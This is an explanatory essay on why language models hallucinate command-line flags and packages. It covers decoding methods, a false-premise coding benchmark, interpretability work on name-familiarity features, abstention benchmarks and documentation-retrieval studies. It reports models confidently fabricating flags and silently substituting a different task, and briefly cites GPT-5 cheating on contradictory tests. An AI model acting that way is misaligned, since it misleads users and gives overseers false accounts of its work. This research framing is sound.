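Suppose someone asks what `rclone sync` does with extra files at the destination. With the program's name in the prompt, the model gives "keeps" a probability of 60% and "deletes" 30%. Without the name, it gives them 80% and 5%. (These figures are also invented.) Ordinary decoding would choose "keeps". CoDA scores "keeps" at log(0.60/0.80) = −0.29 and "deletes" at log(0.30/0.05) = 1.79, so it chooses "deletes", which the name made more likely.

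Such a score could also promote an absurd token whose probability rose only slightly from near zero. CoDA therefore considers only tokens at least a hundredth as probable as the most likely one.

| Test | Model | Ordinary decoding: exact answers | CoDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish a proverb with an unusual word | Llama 2, 7 billion | 28.8% | 41.9% |
| Answer from a passage whose key fact the researchers changed | Llama 2, 7 billion | 8.5% | 26.8% |
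| Give the date of an invented event | Llama 2, 7 billion | 41.4% | 65.0% |
| Complete a rare random-token statement | Mistral, 7 billion | 21.6% | 49.5% |

In the proverb test, for example, the model must write a quotation that begins "Actions speak louder than" and ends in "thoughts". The usual mistake is to end it with "words". The table includes the best results Zhang and colleagues report. Gains on the other tasks in the proverb collection were smaller, between 5.5 and 9.2 points.

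Sampling several answers and keeping the most consistent one lowered Llama's score from 41.4% to 40.2% on the date questions and from 20.8% to 16.4% on the random-token statements. This makes sense if the error is systematic, because the common answer will usually be the most consistent one.

CoDA had little effect on general benchmarks. Llama's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 42.7% to 41.2%, while its score on a set of ordinary search questions rose from 22.1% to 24.3%.

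CoDA has practical drawbacks when used for commands. It needs the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't fully expose, and it has to run the model again for each word it tries removing. It also works only if the model has learned something about the tool. If the name `rclone` hardly changes the probabilities, CoDA has little to amplify. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, CoDA became less effective as P and L increased, so it would probably help least with a long request about a niche tool that has a very popular relative.

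## Requests for flags and packages that do not exist

In the tests described so far, models made errors in answering sound questions, but users' questions can also contain errors. Someone used to rsync might ask, "How do I use `--delete` with `rclone sync`?" This question rests on the false premise that rclone has such a flag. The correct answer is that the flag doesn't exist and that `rclone sync` deletes extra files without it, whereas a bad answer would be instructions for using the flag.

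In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) wrote 270 programming requests that nobody can fulfil and gave them to 17 open-weight models. The models hallucinated on 54% of the requests and refused 31%. In the remaining 15%, they avoided the false part without mentioning it, for example by using a real package in place of a misspelled one. An earlier version of the paper, with twelve models, gives some of the results in more detail.

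### How the benchmark works

The requests cover six programming languages. Some are for things that are theoretically impossible, such as a program that can tell whether any other program will ever finish. Dasu and colleagues call false answers to these "absolute" hallucinations. Other requests name a package, function, protocol or compiler flag that doesn't exist. They call false answers to these "relative", because a developer could later create what is missing.

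The paper's test for telling a hallucination from an ordinary bug is whether a perfect debugger could fix the code without changing what it relies on. A sorting function that stops one item too early is a bug, but a made-up compiler flag in a build file is a hallucination, because the only way to fix the file is to remove the flag. By this test, a flag borrowed from another tool is also a hallucination. The paper treats removed features as outdated knowledge rather than hallucinations, so the old `headscale routes` command would fall outside the benchmark.

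Dasu and colleagues also sort hallucinations by the model's behaviour:

- Confident fabrication is complete code with no warning.
- Hedged compliance is code that comes with a warning that the thing may not exist or may not be possible.
- Task substitution is a solution to a different problem, without any mention of the change.
- Degenerate output is little more than placeholders.

A model could score well on impossible requests by refusing everything. To catch this, Dasu and colleagues slightly changed some of the requests to make 91 solvable ones. In one, they replaced an invented Rust crate with `subtle`, a real one. In the twelve-model version, no model refused any of the solvable requests. The models answered 95% of them correctly and hallucinated on the other 5%.

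That is less reassuring for niche tools, because `subtle` is a widely used crate and a model can recognise it by familiarity alone. If the other solvable requests are similar, they don't show whether a model that rejects unfamiliar names would also reject a real flag of an obscure program.

Two automatic judges assessed the answers. For requests with a planted false name, software extracted the packages that the code used and compared them with the planted name and with copies of the package registries. Anthropic's Claude Opus judged each answer using a note that explained why the request was impossible, and the paper's main figures come from these verdicts.

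To check Claude, the researchers labelled answers to 138 requests by hand without seeing its verdicts. In the twelve-model version, Claude agreed with them 82% of the time. Two judges will sometimes agree by luck, so the paper also reports kappa, which corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The reported value is 0.73, which implies a chance agreement of about 33%, since (0.82 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) ≈ 0.73. When the software and Claude reached the same verdict, that verdict matched the human label 92% of the time. Disagreement on 18% of answers is too little to explain the largest differences in the results, but could easily account for a gap of a few points.

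### The invented flag `-Zsecure-runtime`

One request involved `-Zsecure-runtime`, an invented flag for `rustc`, the Rust compiler. Sixteen of the 17 models treated the flag as real. One described it as unstable and requiring a nightly toolchain, the experimental version of the compiler published every night.

Real `-Z` flags set unstable options and are available only on nightly, according to Rust's *Command-line Arguments*. Some concern security. For example, Rust's *Exploit Mitigations* lists the nightly feature `-Z sanitizer=cfi`, which makes it harder for an attacker to take control of a running program. Rust's page on the sanitizers writes the flag without a space, as `-Zsanitizer=cfi`, and includes it among those suitable for production use as well as testing.

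The invented flag has the right prefix, and its name describes something that real flags with that prefix do. But `secure-runtime` was not among the 60 unstable compiler flags that Rust's *The Unstable Book* listed in April 2025.

The remark about nightly sounds like knowledge of this particular flag, but a model can produce it from the prefix alone. In terms of probability,

odds that the flag exists after the remark = odds before × P(remark | flag exists) / P(remark | flag doesn't exist)

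If a model says "this flag requires nightly Rust" equally often about real and invented `-Z` flags, the remark is no evidence of whether a particular flag exists. A user who knows some Rust may find the answer more convincing than a beginner would, because they can confirm that `-Z` flags need nightly.

Trying the flag could mislead the user further. In Rust's source code, the error for using `-Z` on the stable compiler reads "the option `Z` is only accepted on the nightly compiler", followed by a suggestion to switch to nightly. The compiler probably checks this before it looks at the rest of the flag. If so, the error would seem to confirm the model's answer, and the user would have to install nightly to find out that the flag isn't real. Running `rustc -Z help`, which lists the available options, is a better test.

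C and C++ compilers have a similar family of flags. The Open Source Security Foundation's *Compiler Options Hardening Guide for C and C++* recommends `-fstack-clash-protection` and `-fstack-protector-strong`, both of which exist. The benchmark's `-fconstant-time` doesn't exist, but its name resembles theirs. To illustrate the error, Dasu and colleagues describe a build file that combines it with `-fno-side-channels`, which doesn't exist either but follows these compilers' convention of using `-fno-` to switch a feature off.

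When asked about a Rust crate that does not exist, DeepCoder, a model with 14 billion parameters, attributed a real crate's function to it. The request formed the invented crate's name by adding a word to serde, the name of a popular library for converting data to formats such as JSON. DeepCoder gave installation instructions and told the user to call `serde_json::to_string()`, a real function that belongs to the crate `serde_json`. For the version number, which did not exist, the model wrote only `0.x.y` and told the user to replace it.

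### Which false names models reject

Models were much better at rejecting a false name when it looked wrong. Across the 17 models, they hallucinated on 14% of requests with misspelled package names and 94% of those with plausible but fictional npm packages. The twelve-model version gives figures for more types of request:

| Type of request | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| Invented npm package | 98% |
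| Invented Rust crate | 89% |
| Invented build flag | 85% |
| Invented algorithm with a name | 79% |
| Distributed system with guarantees that theory rules out | 73% |
| Algorithm faster or more accurate than theory allows | 55% |
| Impossible security guarantee | 46% |
| Library requested in the wrong language | 30% |
| Misspelled package name | 14% |

The 85% figure for build flags is the most relevant one here to command-line flags. It comes from compilers, which have far more documentation than most niche tools. A model that accepts a false flag for `rustc` is probably no more likely to reject one for a program that barely appears in its training data.

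A library requested in the wrong language resembles a borrowed flag, since the name is real but belongs somewhere else. Models made this mistake 30% of the time, much less often than they accepted invented flags. But nearly every page about a popular library makes clear which language it is for, whereas a flag like `--delete` exists in rsync and many other programs, so it doesn't look out of place in an rclone command. I expect models to catch a borrowed flag less often than a library in the wrong language, though nobody seems to have tested this.

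Some models used the correct package without mentioning the misspelling, so the low rate for misspelled names doesn't mean that the models pointed out the other 86%. Correcting the name this way is transfer working as it should, because the user usually meant the familiar name that is one letter away. The same habit would be harmful if the model replaced a real but unfamiliar flag in a niche tool with a better-known one.

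Models also accepted invented names more readily in some languages than in others. The rates were 98% for npm, 89% for Rust, 70% for Go packages, 66% for Python modules and 40% for Java classes and other parts of Java's libraries. Dasu and colleagues suggest that models do better in languages with more training data. More training data can't explain the npm result, since JavaScript is one of the most widely used languages.

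The type of name may matter more. npm has millions of packages, so an unfamiliar one could well exist. One invented Java name, `java.util.concurrent.ConstantTimeMap`, would have to be in Java's standard library, whose contents are fixed and thoroughly documented, so a missing name is easier to notice.

Some of these figures rest on very few requests. The npm rate comes from twelve, and nine of those misled all twelve models. Over the whole benchmark, the choice of request explained 36% of the variation in whether a model hallucinated, while the choice of model explained 14%. (A different selection of requests or models would change both numbers.)

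### The effect of wording

Dasu and colleagues put each request into one of ten templates, each resembling a different situation at work. Across the 17 models, requests for internal documentation led to hallucinations 64% of the time, and casual questions did so 44% of the time.

The twelve-model version gives rates for all ten templates. The highest were for "For our internal docs, write a short example" (69%) and a template about modernising a service (68%). The lowest were for "Quick question, how do I" (52%) and a template in which the user was learning the language (51%). The rate was 59% when the prompt mentioned a deadline and 61% when it mentioned a request from a tech lead.

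Dasu and colleagues think the important difference is whether someone seems to have approved the task already. A request for documentation implies that the flag is in use and only needs describing. A learner's question calls for an explanation, which gives the model more reason to check the premise. This fits the rates and would also explain why pressure from a deadline or a manager made little difference.

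The size of the effect is very uncertain. Each template was tested on different requests, and in the twelve-model version the documentation template covered 23 requests and the casual one 30. The gap between the documentation template and the two question templates was 17.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.0 to 31.3. Wording can matter a great deal in closed models too, at least on other impossible tasks. In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), where the tests contradicted the instructions, a different prompt cut GPT-5's rate of cheating from 92% to 1%.

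Even the casual template is worded as a question about how to do something with the false name, so it assumes that the thing exists. None of the ten templates is worded as a question about whether it exists. A question such as "Does `rustc` have a flag called `-Zsecure-runtime`?" might have produced many more correct answers, but the benchmark didn't include any like it.

A user can also ask about the behaviour without naming a flag. The question "What does `rclone sync` do with extra files at the destination?" contains no false name for the model to accept. The model could still answer with rsync's behaviour, but the error would then come from the model rather than the question.

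### The effect of scale

The hallucination rate on theoretical impossibilities fell from 84% in the smallest models to 32% in the largest, but the rate on plausible names of things that don't exist fell only from 88% to 61%.

The difference was even bigger in the twelve-model version, where Dasu and colleagues compared the four models with the lowest overall hallucination rates to the four with the highest. The best four hallucinated on 23% of the theoretical requests, against 82% for the worst four. For invented npm packages, Rust crates and system integrations, the figures were 87% and 98%. The two versions group the models differently, so they aren't directly comparable, but both show much less progress on invented names than on theoretical requests.

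The likely reason is that people write about famous impossibilities, so a model's training text often states that no program can decide whether every other program will finish. Before this benchmark, probably no page mentioned that `rustc` lacks a flag called `-Zsecure-runtime`. A model could reject the flag only by detecting that the name was missing from everything it had learned about the compiler. With a niche tool, the model may not have learned all the real flags either.

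Training a model to reason before it answers didn't reliably reduce hallucination. In the twelve-model version, DeepSeek-R1, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, hallucinated on 69% of the impossible requests. Qwen2.5-Coder, a closely related model of the same size that doesn't reason first, hallucinated on 37%. The other reasoning model, the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss, hallucinated on 46%.

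Overall, the 17 models hallucinated on 54% of the impossible requests, and 66% of those hallucinations carried no caveat. About 36% of the impossible requests therefore received a hallucinated answer with no caveat.

Better models gave more warnings. In the twelve-model version, the two oldest models hedged in 4% of their hallucinations and the three best in 43%. Hedged answers also rose from roughly 3% of all impossible requests to 15%, even though the best models hallucinated less.

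In one case, Qwen3-Coder was asked to write a table that holds unlimited entries in one megabyte of memory without any collisions. It said this was mathematically impossible and then wrote "a practical implementation". Dasu and colleagues conclude that models learn to notice a problem before they learn to act on it. Their evidence compares different models at one point in time, so it doesn't show that any single model went through these stages. The researchers also suspect that training rewards confident answers over admissions of ignorance.

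The benchmark counts a hedged answer as a hallucination. This is strict, because a warning such as "this flag may not exist" is useful to someone who reads the answer, though much less so if they copy only the command.

### Planted names and names that models volunteer

The 85% for build flags does not measure how often models invent flags, because the user supplied the false name in the requests about flags and packages, and the model only had to accept it. To volunteer a false flag, a model has to generate the name itself instead of the correct one.

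Nonexistent packages rarely appeared in the models' answers to other kinds of request in the benchmark. Dasu and colleagues checked 522 hallucinations about theoretical impossibilities and found such packages in only three. The models nearly always attempted the impossible task with real packages and made false claims about the result.

The two habits seem to be related, though. Across the twelve models, those that hallucinated more on the impossible requests also hallucinated more on the solvable ones (correlation 0.81). One solvable request asked for a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. DeepCoder recommended the "Davies-Gilbert construction", which doesn't exist. Half of the name probably comes from the Davies–Meyer construction, a well-known way to build hash functions, although nothing in the request suggested either name.

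Dasu and colleagues didn't test any closed frontier models, such as the current versions of GPT, Claude or Gemini, which may do much better. The tested models also answered each request once, without tools. A coding agent with a compiler could run `rustc -Z help` before answering, or see an error afterwards. For packages, Dasu and colleagues recommend that agents check every name against the live registry. This would catch most invented names, but not those that somebody has since registered.

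Outside of research, users also put false names in prompts by mistake. A user may remember a flag from a different program, copy one from an old tutorial, or get one from another model. Suppose a model writes a script with an invented flag in a branch that rarely runs, so nobody sees the error. Later, a colleague asks a second model to document the script. The request now includes the flag, and requests worded this way produced some of the most hallucinations in the benchmark.

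## Why a model answers instead of saying it does not know

Most of the errors described so far would have been harmless if the model had answered "I don't know". Developers train models to give that answer, which sometimes works but often fails. Two lines of research help explain why it fails. One studies signals inside models that a name is familiar, and the other studies how developers train and grade models.

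### Features that respond to familiar names

A model represents each token in a prompt as a long list of numbers, called activations, and updates the list layer by layer. Researchers can train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to split these lists into thousands of components called features. Many features are active only for one recognisable thing, such as a topic or a language.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for features that depend on whether a model knows about a name. They asked two of Google's small Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They discarded the names in between and scored each feature at the last token of the name:

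separation score = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it

The features that best separated familiar names from unfamiliar ones were in the middle layers and worked for all four kinds of name. One was active for *12 Angry Men* and "Yellow Submarine". Another was active for "20 Angry Men", "Turquoise Submarine" and "Michael Joordan", so a small change to a famous name was enough to make it register as unfamiliar. This is weak evidence that a tool's name can also register as unfamiliar when it resembles a better-known one.

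The researchers then changed these features while the chat version of the model answered 100 questions about unknown names. When they boosted the unknown-name feature, the 2-billion-parameter model refused almost every question, and it also refused to answer about a well-known basketball player. When they removed the feature from the model's weights, refusals fell sharply. Boosting the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had previously declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1.

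Asking the model whether it knew a name was less reliable than reading its activations. When Ferrando and colleagues asked "Are you sure you know" a given player or film, the model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names.

### The default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completed the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball", but when asked as a chat assistant which sport he plays, it replied that it had no definite record of such a person.

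The researchers traced the second answer to a group of "can't answer" features, which appear to be active by default whenever a user addresses the assistant. Unfamiliar names strengthen these features. Familiar names, such as Michael Jordan, activate "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features and turn off the default refusal.

| Question | Change to the features | Result |
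|---|---|---|
| Which sport does Michael Batkin play? | Boost "known answer" | Names an apparently random sport, such as chess |
| Which sport does Michael Jordan play? | Suppress "known answer" | Sometimes gives a word such as "Hypothetical" |
| Which sport does Michael Jordan play? | Boost "unknown name" | Not enough to cause a refusal |
| Name a paper by Josh Batson | Boost "known answer" | Invents an answer instead of declining |
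| Name a paper by Andrej Karpathy | Suppress "known answer" | Eventually declines instead of giving a wrong answer |

The last row shows how the mechanism can fail. The unmodified model credited Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, with "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper by other people. Several "known answer" features were weakly active. The researchers' explanation is that the model recognised the name, which suppressed the refusal, but had no paper to associate with it. It then produced the most plausible title available, a famous one from the same field.

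Recognising a program's name could stop a model from saying that it does not know one of the program's flags. The name appears in every document about the program, but any one flag appears in only a few, so a model probably learns to recognise the name well before it learns the flags. Asked about a flag it has not learned, it would then answer with one from a better-known related tool. If this is right, a model is more likely to get flags wrong for moderately well-known tools than for obscure ones, because it would not recognise an obscure tool's name and would still say it does not know.

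Nobody seems to have tested this on software tools. The closest work, *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tahimic and Cheng, 2025), applied the method of Ferrando and colleagues to short Python problems. Its best feature for predicting faulty programs distinguished them from correct ones only slightly better than chance. Boosting a feature associated with correct code fixed 4.04% of the faulty programs and broke 14.66% of the correct ones. But a whole program can fail for many reasons, so these results are weak evidence about whether models have a usable signal for unfamiliar tool names.

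Some of Anthropic's evidence is also thin. It comes from a few prompts given to one small model, and the researchers had to change the features far beyond their normal levels to get these effects. They conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

### Recognition without refusal

Later experiments support the first half of the explanation, that models recognise names before they know much about them. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, tested four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters on famous, obscure and invented names. Even in the smallest model, the activations separated famous names from invented ones almost perfectly. Reliable factual knowledge appeared mainly in the larger models. Under strict grading, the four models answered reliably for 0, 2, 10 and 19 of 42 famous athletes. A more lenient grader, which accepted answers cut off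 by the length limit, gave 6, 16, 24 and 33. The small models often identified an athlete correctly and then added a title they had never won.

*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) contains a similar warning about its own detector of invented names: a model can register that something exists without having any usable facts about it.

The second half, in which an unfamiliar name leads to a refusal, is less certain. Of the 2,520 answers to the athlete questions in Brzezinka's study, only two were refusals and one was hedged, although two-thirds were about obscure or invented people. The prompt probably contributed, because it asked for one sentence and didn't say that the model could decline. But Dasu and colleagues found much the same with programming requests, where even a model with 671 billion parameters fabricated an answer for every nonexistent npm package and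 Rust crate. It can't have recognised those names, so a model can answer confidently without mistaking the whole name for a familiar one. Some models may have only a weak default tendency to refuse, or none.

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found that a simple classifier could tell without error, from the activations of the smaller Gemma 2 model, whether a question concerned something real or something invented, such as the capital of "Norlandia". The model still fabricated answers to about 70% of the questions about invented things. Pushing its activations along one direction that signalled an invented name cut this to about 40%. Pushing them along another direction, which detected invented names just as well, produced more fabrication.

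The researchers had more success when they turned the first direction 15 degrees towards one that promotes refusals. The model then refused 60% of questions about plausible inventions, such as who signed the "Treaty of Valmora", up from 13%, and wrongly refused only 1.8% of questions about real things.

Galeone and colleagues amplified an unknown-name feature by up to 50 times and saw no change in refusals. This seems to contradict the 2024 experiments, in which Ferrando and colleagues got the same model to refuse almost every question. The position of the feature may explain the difference. Galeone and colleagues used a feature in layer 22 of 26, but two of the attention heads that fetch facts about a name are in layers 18 and 20, so a change in layer 22 would come too late to affect them.

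### Questions that invite a guess

The kind of fact requested also affects whether a model declines. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked four small models 200 questions about invented subjects for each of 15 relations, such as a landmark's country or a company's chief executive. For each relation, they also measured how well a single formula could convert the model's representation of a real subject into its representation of the answer. The formula worked well for landmarks and countries and less well for companies and executives.

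The models invented answers instead of declining more often when the formula worked better (correlations of 0.58 to 0.84). For example, a model answered "United States" when asked for the country of the nonexistent "Tedoso Hall". Lu and colleagues suggest that a regular relation lets a model produce a plausible answer for any subject, known or not. Their evidence is correlational, and they did not intervene on the mechanism.

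The relation between a program and its trial-run flag may be regular in this way, since so many programs use `--dry-run`. If so, a model would tend to answer rather than decline, and would often be right. In the same study, answers about real subjects were more accurate when the relation was regular.

A wrong answer's fame alone doesn't seem to make a model more likely to choose it. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reports fewer errors on questions about scientists when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. In one GPT setting, the error rate fell from 13.52% to 8.20%. The paper attributes the errors to associations between particular names and particular institutions, awards or fields. For rclone, the equivalent would be the association between `sync` and `--delete`, and rsync's fame would matter only by strengthening that association.

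Some of those errors occurred even though the model could state the relevant facts when asked for them separately. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) calls this a semantic illusion, and uses "confabulation" only for cases where the model gets the fact wrong however the question is worded. Abstaining is the best a model can do with a confabulation, but abstaining in the case of an illusion, which includes many cases of overshadowing, loses an answer that a different prompt might have recovered.

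### Facts seen once in training

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the first stage of training makes some errors unavoidable, and that the usual way of grading models then discourages them from answering "I don't know".

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" uses birthdays, which follow no pattern, as its main example. If 20% of the birthday facts in a training corpus appear exactly once, the paper expects a model that has only been pretrained to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The model might memorise the facts that appear once, but their share indicates how much is missing from the corpus. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, if a fifth of a sample consists of things seen only once, about a fifth of new observations will be of things the sample didn't contain.

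In full, the theorem puts a lower limit on the error rate that holds with at least 99% probability:

error rate ≥ s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose question appears only once, w is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and N is the number of training examples. The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration. A calibrated model is one whose probabilities match its results, so that answers it rates at 70% are right about 70% of the time. For birthdays, w is 364. With s at 20%, 100 million examples and no miscalibration, the limit is

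0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015 − 0 = 0.18

The theorem allows for systems that never hallucinate. One example is a program that looks up answers to a fixed list of questions and says "I don't know" to everything else. But the first stage of training rewards predicting ordinary text, which such a program would do very badly.

The theorem only partly applies to flags. It assumes that each right answer is random and unrelated to the others, which isn't true of flags that follow a shared convention. It also gives no information about defaults with two possible values, such as whether a tool keeps or deletes extra files. In that case w is 1, so the term 2/w is 2 and the limit falls below zero. The theorem applies best to arbitrary names, such as Headscale's `approve-routes`.

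Researchers also disagree about what should count as an error. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in the framework behind the original version of this result, a statement is a fact only if it belongs to the range of documents the corpus is drawn from. A correct guess about an undocumented flag would therefore count as a hallucination. In reply to a similar concern, Kalai and colleagues say that if the training data contain no errors, their limit holds whether "hallucination" means a false statement or one the data do not support. They expect the errors in real corpora to make the problem worse.

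### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Later training could teach a model to decline to answer when it doesn't know. But developers compare models on benchmarks, and most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for anything else, so a model that guesses can score higher than one that says "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade this way. The tenth gives partial credit for admitting uncertainty, though possibly less than for a passable answer that contains a hallucination.

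Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the instructions and subtract t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A model that has probability p of being right then expects

score = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is above zero, the score for abstaining, only when p is greater than t. The table shows this expected score for a question about a flag at three levels of confidence.

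| Chance that the flag is right | No penalty | Penalty 1 (t = 50%) | Penalty 3 (t = 75%) | Penalty 9 (t = 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.40 | −0.20 | −1.40 | −5.00 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.40 | −0.20 | −2.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Without a penalty, even the 40% guess is worth making. With a penalty of 1, the model should abstain at 40% and answer at 70%. (The paper gives the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

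The right confidence threshold for answering depends on what the command does. A wrong flag for coloured output wastes a minute, so a guess is fine, but a wrong guess about whether `sync` deletes files could destroy someone's backup. Kalai and colleagues accept that no benchmark can match its penalties to the harm errors cause in every application. They argue that stating any threshold is still better than giving the model no indication of how much an error matters.

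A penalty also won't prevent a wrong answer if the model is confident enough in it. In the earlier pooling example, the model was 86% confident in the wrong default, so it would still answer under a penalty of 3 and would abstain only under the penalty of 9.

Kalai and colleagues argue that letting a model search for what it doesn't know does not solve the problem, because searches sometimes fail and right-or-wrong grading then rewards a guess just as before. They also argue that adding a few hallucination tests would not be enough, since a model that abstained well on those could still score worse on all the others.

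The weakest part of the argument is the link between benchmarks and training. The paper offers proofs and a survey of benchmarks, but no experiment showing that different grading produces a more careful model. Developers also train models directly to abstain. For example, Google included examples that encourage refusals when it trained Gemma 2, and reported that these examples improved factual accuracy.

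### Abstention in current models

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, already penalises wrong answers by subtracting the percentage wrong from the percentage right to give a net score. The first version has 6,000 difficult questions in six fields, including software engineering. Models answer without tools and are told in the prompt that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

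The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get fully right, not by the total number of answers. It measures how often a model that lacks the right answer gives a wrong one instead of declining or answering in part.

At launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero, but scores have risen a lot since. The last two rows below come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), which dropped questions that had become too easy, so they aren't directly comparable with the first two. Several figures are calculated from the published ones and are approximate.

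| Model | Version | Right | Wrong | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 1 | 39% | 49% | −10 | 81% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 1 | 57% | 37% | 20 | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 1.1 | 68% | 22% | 46 | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 1.1 | 59% | 5% | 54 | 11% |

From GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, the share of right answers rose by 18 percentage points, but the hallucination rate didn't fall. GPT-5.5 made fewer errors because it could answer more questions correctly, but it still answered nearly every question it couldn't get right. Claude Fable 5.1 can answer more questions correctly than GPT-5.5, but when it lacks the answer, it still gives a wrong one about two times in three. Gemini 4 Carbon gets fewer questions right than Fable but makes less than a quarter as many errors.

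The ranking of these two models also depends on the grading. Fable leads by nine points if only right answers count, but Gemini leads by eight if each error loses a point. A penalty of a little over half a point is enough to reverse the order, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would see Gemini's caution as a weakness.

However, a model can get a low hallucination rate by declining to answer. On an earlier leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to a model with only a billion parameters. Such a small model can't know many of the answers, so it must have declined most of the questions. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with the net score, since a model that declined every question would have scored zero and placed fourth at launch. In practice, every model attempted at least 42% of the questions.

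Some of the benchmark's questions come from developers' own manuals, so it does cover software documentation. One example in the grading instructions, which is very close to a question about a flag, asks which value of Python's `-X` option has the same effect as setting the environment variable `PYTHONPYCACHEPREFIX` (the answer is `pycache_prefix=PATH`). But Python is among the best-documented software. The current results are broken down by programming language but not by how well known a tool is, so they don't show whether Gemini 4 Carbon would be equally cautious about a program with one README and a handful of users.

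## Shell commands written with and without the manual

A model that says "I don't know" does no damage, but it leaves the user without a command. Nearly every program has a manual page or `--help` output that contains the facts the model lacks. If the only problem were that the model didn't know the target tool, putting that text in the prompt would solve it.

### Commands learned from examples

In 2020, the NeurIPS conference hosted a competition to turn English requests into commands for Bash, the usual shell on Linux. *NeurIPS 2020 NLC2CMD Competition* (Agarwal, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2021) describes the results. The organisers gave the teams about 10,000 pairs of requests and commands for training. `find`, a program for locating files, dominated the data.

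The best systems wrote `find` commands well, but they also used `find` where it wasn't needed. Copying `install.txt` to the home folder needs only `cp`, but all three top systems wrote a `find` command. They also often got flags wrong. Copying a folder requires `cp -R`. Two of the three left out `-R`, so the copy would have failed, and the third wrote `cd` instead of `cp`.

The scoring ignored file names and looked only at programs and flags. For a command with one program, the formulas were

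flag score = (2 × flags in both commands − distinct flags in either) / larger number of flags

score = confidence × (1 + flag score) / 2

A command that used the wrong program scored −1 times the system's confidence, so using `find` instead of `cp` with full confidence would score −1. Using `cp` without `-R` would give a flag score of (0 − 1)/1 = −1 and a total of 0.

The winning system averaged 0.532 out of 1. A much simpler entry returned the training commands whose requests were worded most like the new one, and its best version scored 0.472. Reusing commands from similar past requests was evidently enough to reach most of the winner's score, perhaps partly because the training and test data may have overlapped.

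The organisers also supplied Ubuntu's manual pages, but no finalist used them.

### Manuals for programs outside the training examples

In *DocPrompting*, Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2022) did use the manuals. They took 9,187 requests, covering 1,879 commands from the common `tar` to the obscure `faketime`, from tldr, a volunteer project that collects short examples of command use. No command in the test set appeared in the training set, so the training examples never showed the models how to use the flags of the commands they were tested on.

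That separation applies only to the researchers' own training. The models had already learned from large amounts of public text, which must have mentioned many of these programs. Zhou and colleagues used an older version of Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, because they suspected the newer one had trained on the test set.

The retrieval system first chose one manual, then picked the ten paragraphs in it that best matched the request. Each paragraph covers a single point, such as one flag. In some tests, the researchers also told the model which program to use.

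| Model | Program named in the prompt? | Exact matches without the manual | With the manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | No | 0.76% | 9.16% |
| T5 | Yes | 12.96% | 22.55% |
| Codex | No | 8.94% | 9.29% |
| Codex | Yes | 22.44% | 32.43% |

The rows with a named program are closest to a question about rclone, where the user knows the tool and needs the flags. The manual raised both models' scores on those rows by about ten percentage points. Even with the manual, two-thirds of Codex's commands didn't match the reference, though some of them may have been correct, since a command with a long flag isn't an exact match if the reference uses the short one.

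Zhou and colleagues also tried replacing the manual paragraphs with solved examples from the training set, all for other programs. The smallest model, GPT-Neo-125M, chose the right program 11.96% of the time with no help, 6.68% with the examples and 25.32% with the manual. Its exact matches fell from 1.94% with no help to 0.32% with the examples. The examples showed the model other programs, and it borrowed from them. A larger GPT-Neo model did only slightly worse with the examples than without.

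Documentation for a related function can have the same effect. In one of the study's Python tasks, the model had to save a table without its column names, which takes `df.to_csv('filename.csv', header=False)`. The search returned the pages for `to_csv` and its counterpart, `read_csv`. The model wrote `skiprows=1`, which `read_csv` accepts but `to_csv` does not.

### Newer models on everyday commands

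For *LLM-Supported Natural Language to Bash Translation* (2025), Westenfelder, Hemberg and colleagues prepared 300 tasks, each with two correct commands. They ran each model's command in a disposable Linux system and compared the result with that of a correct command. GPT-4o scored highest, at 74%.

The paper describes three kinds of failure: extra text around the command, the wrong program, and invalid Bash syntax. Wrong flags are not among them. It also reports the probabilities that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model assigned to the correct commands. The first token, which names the program, was on average about 10,000 times less probable than the tokens after it. Once the model had the right program, it usually got the flags right too.

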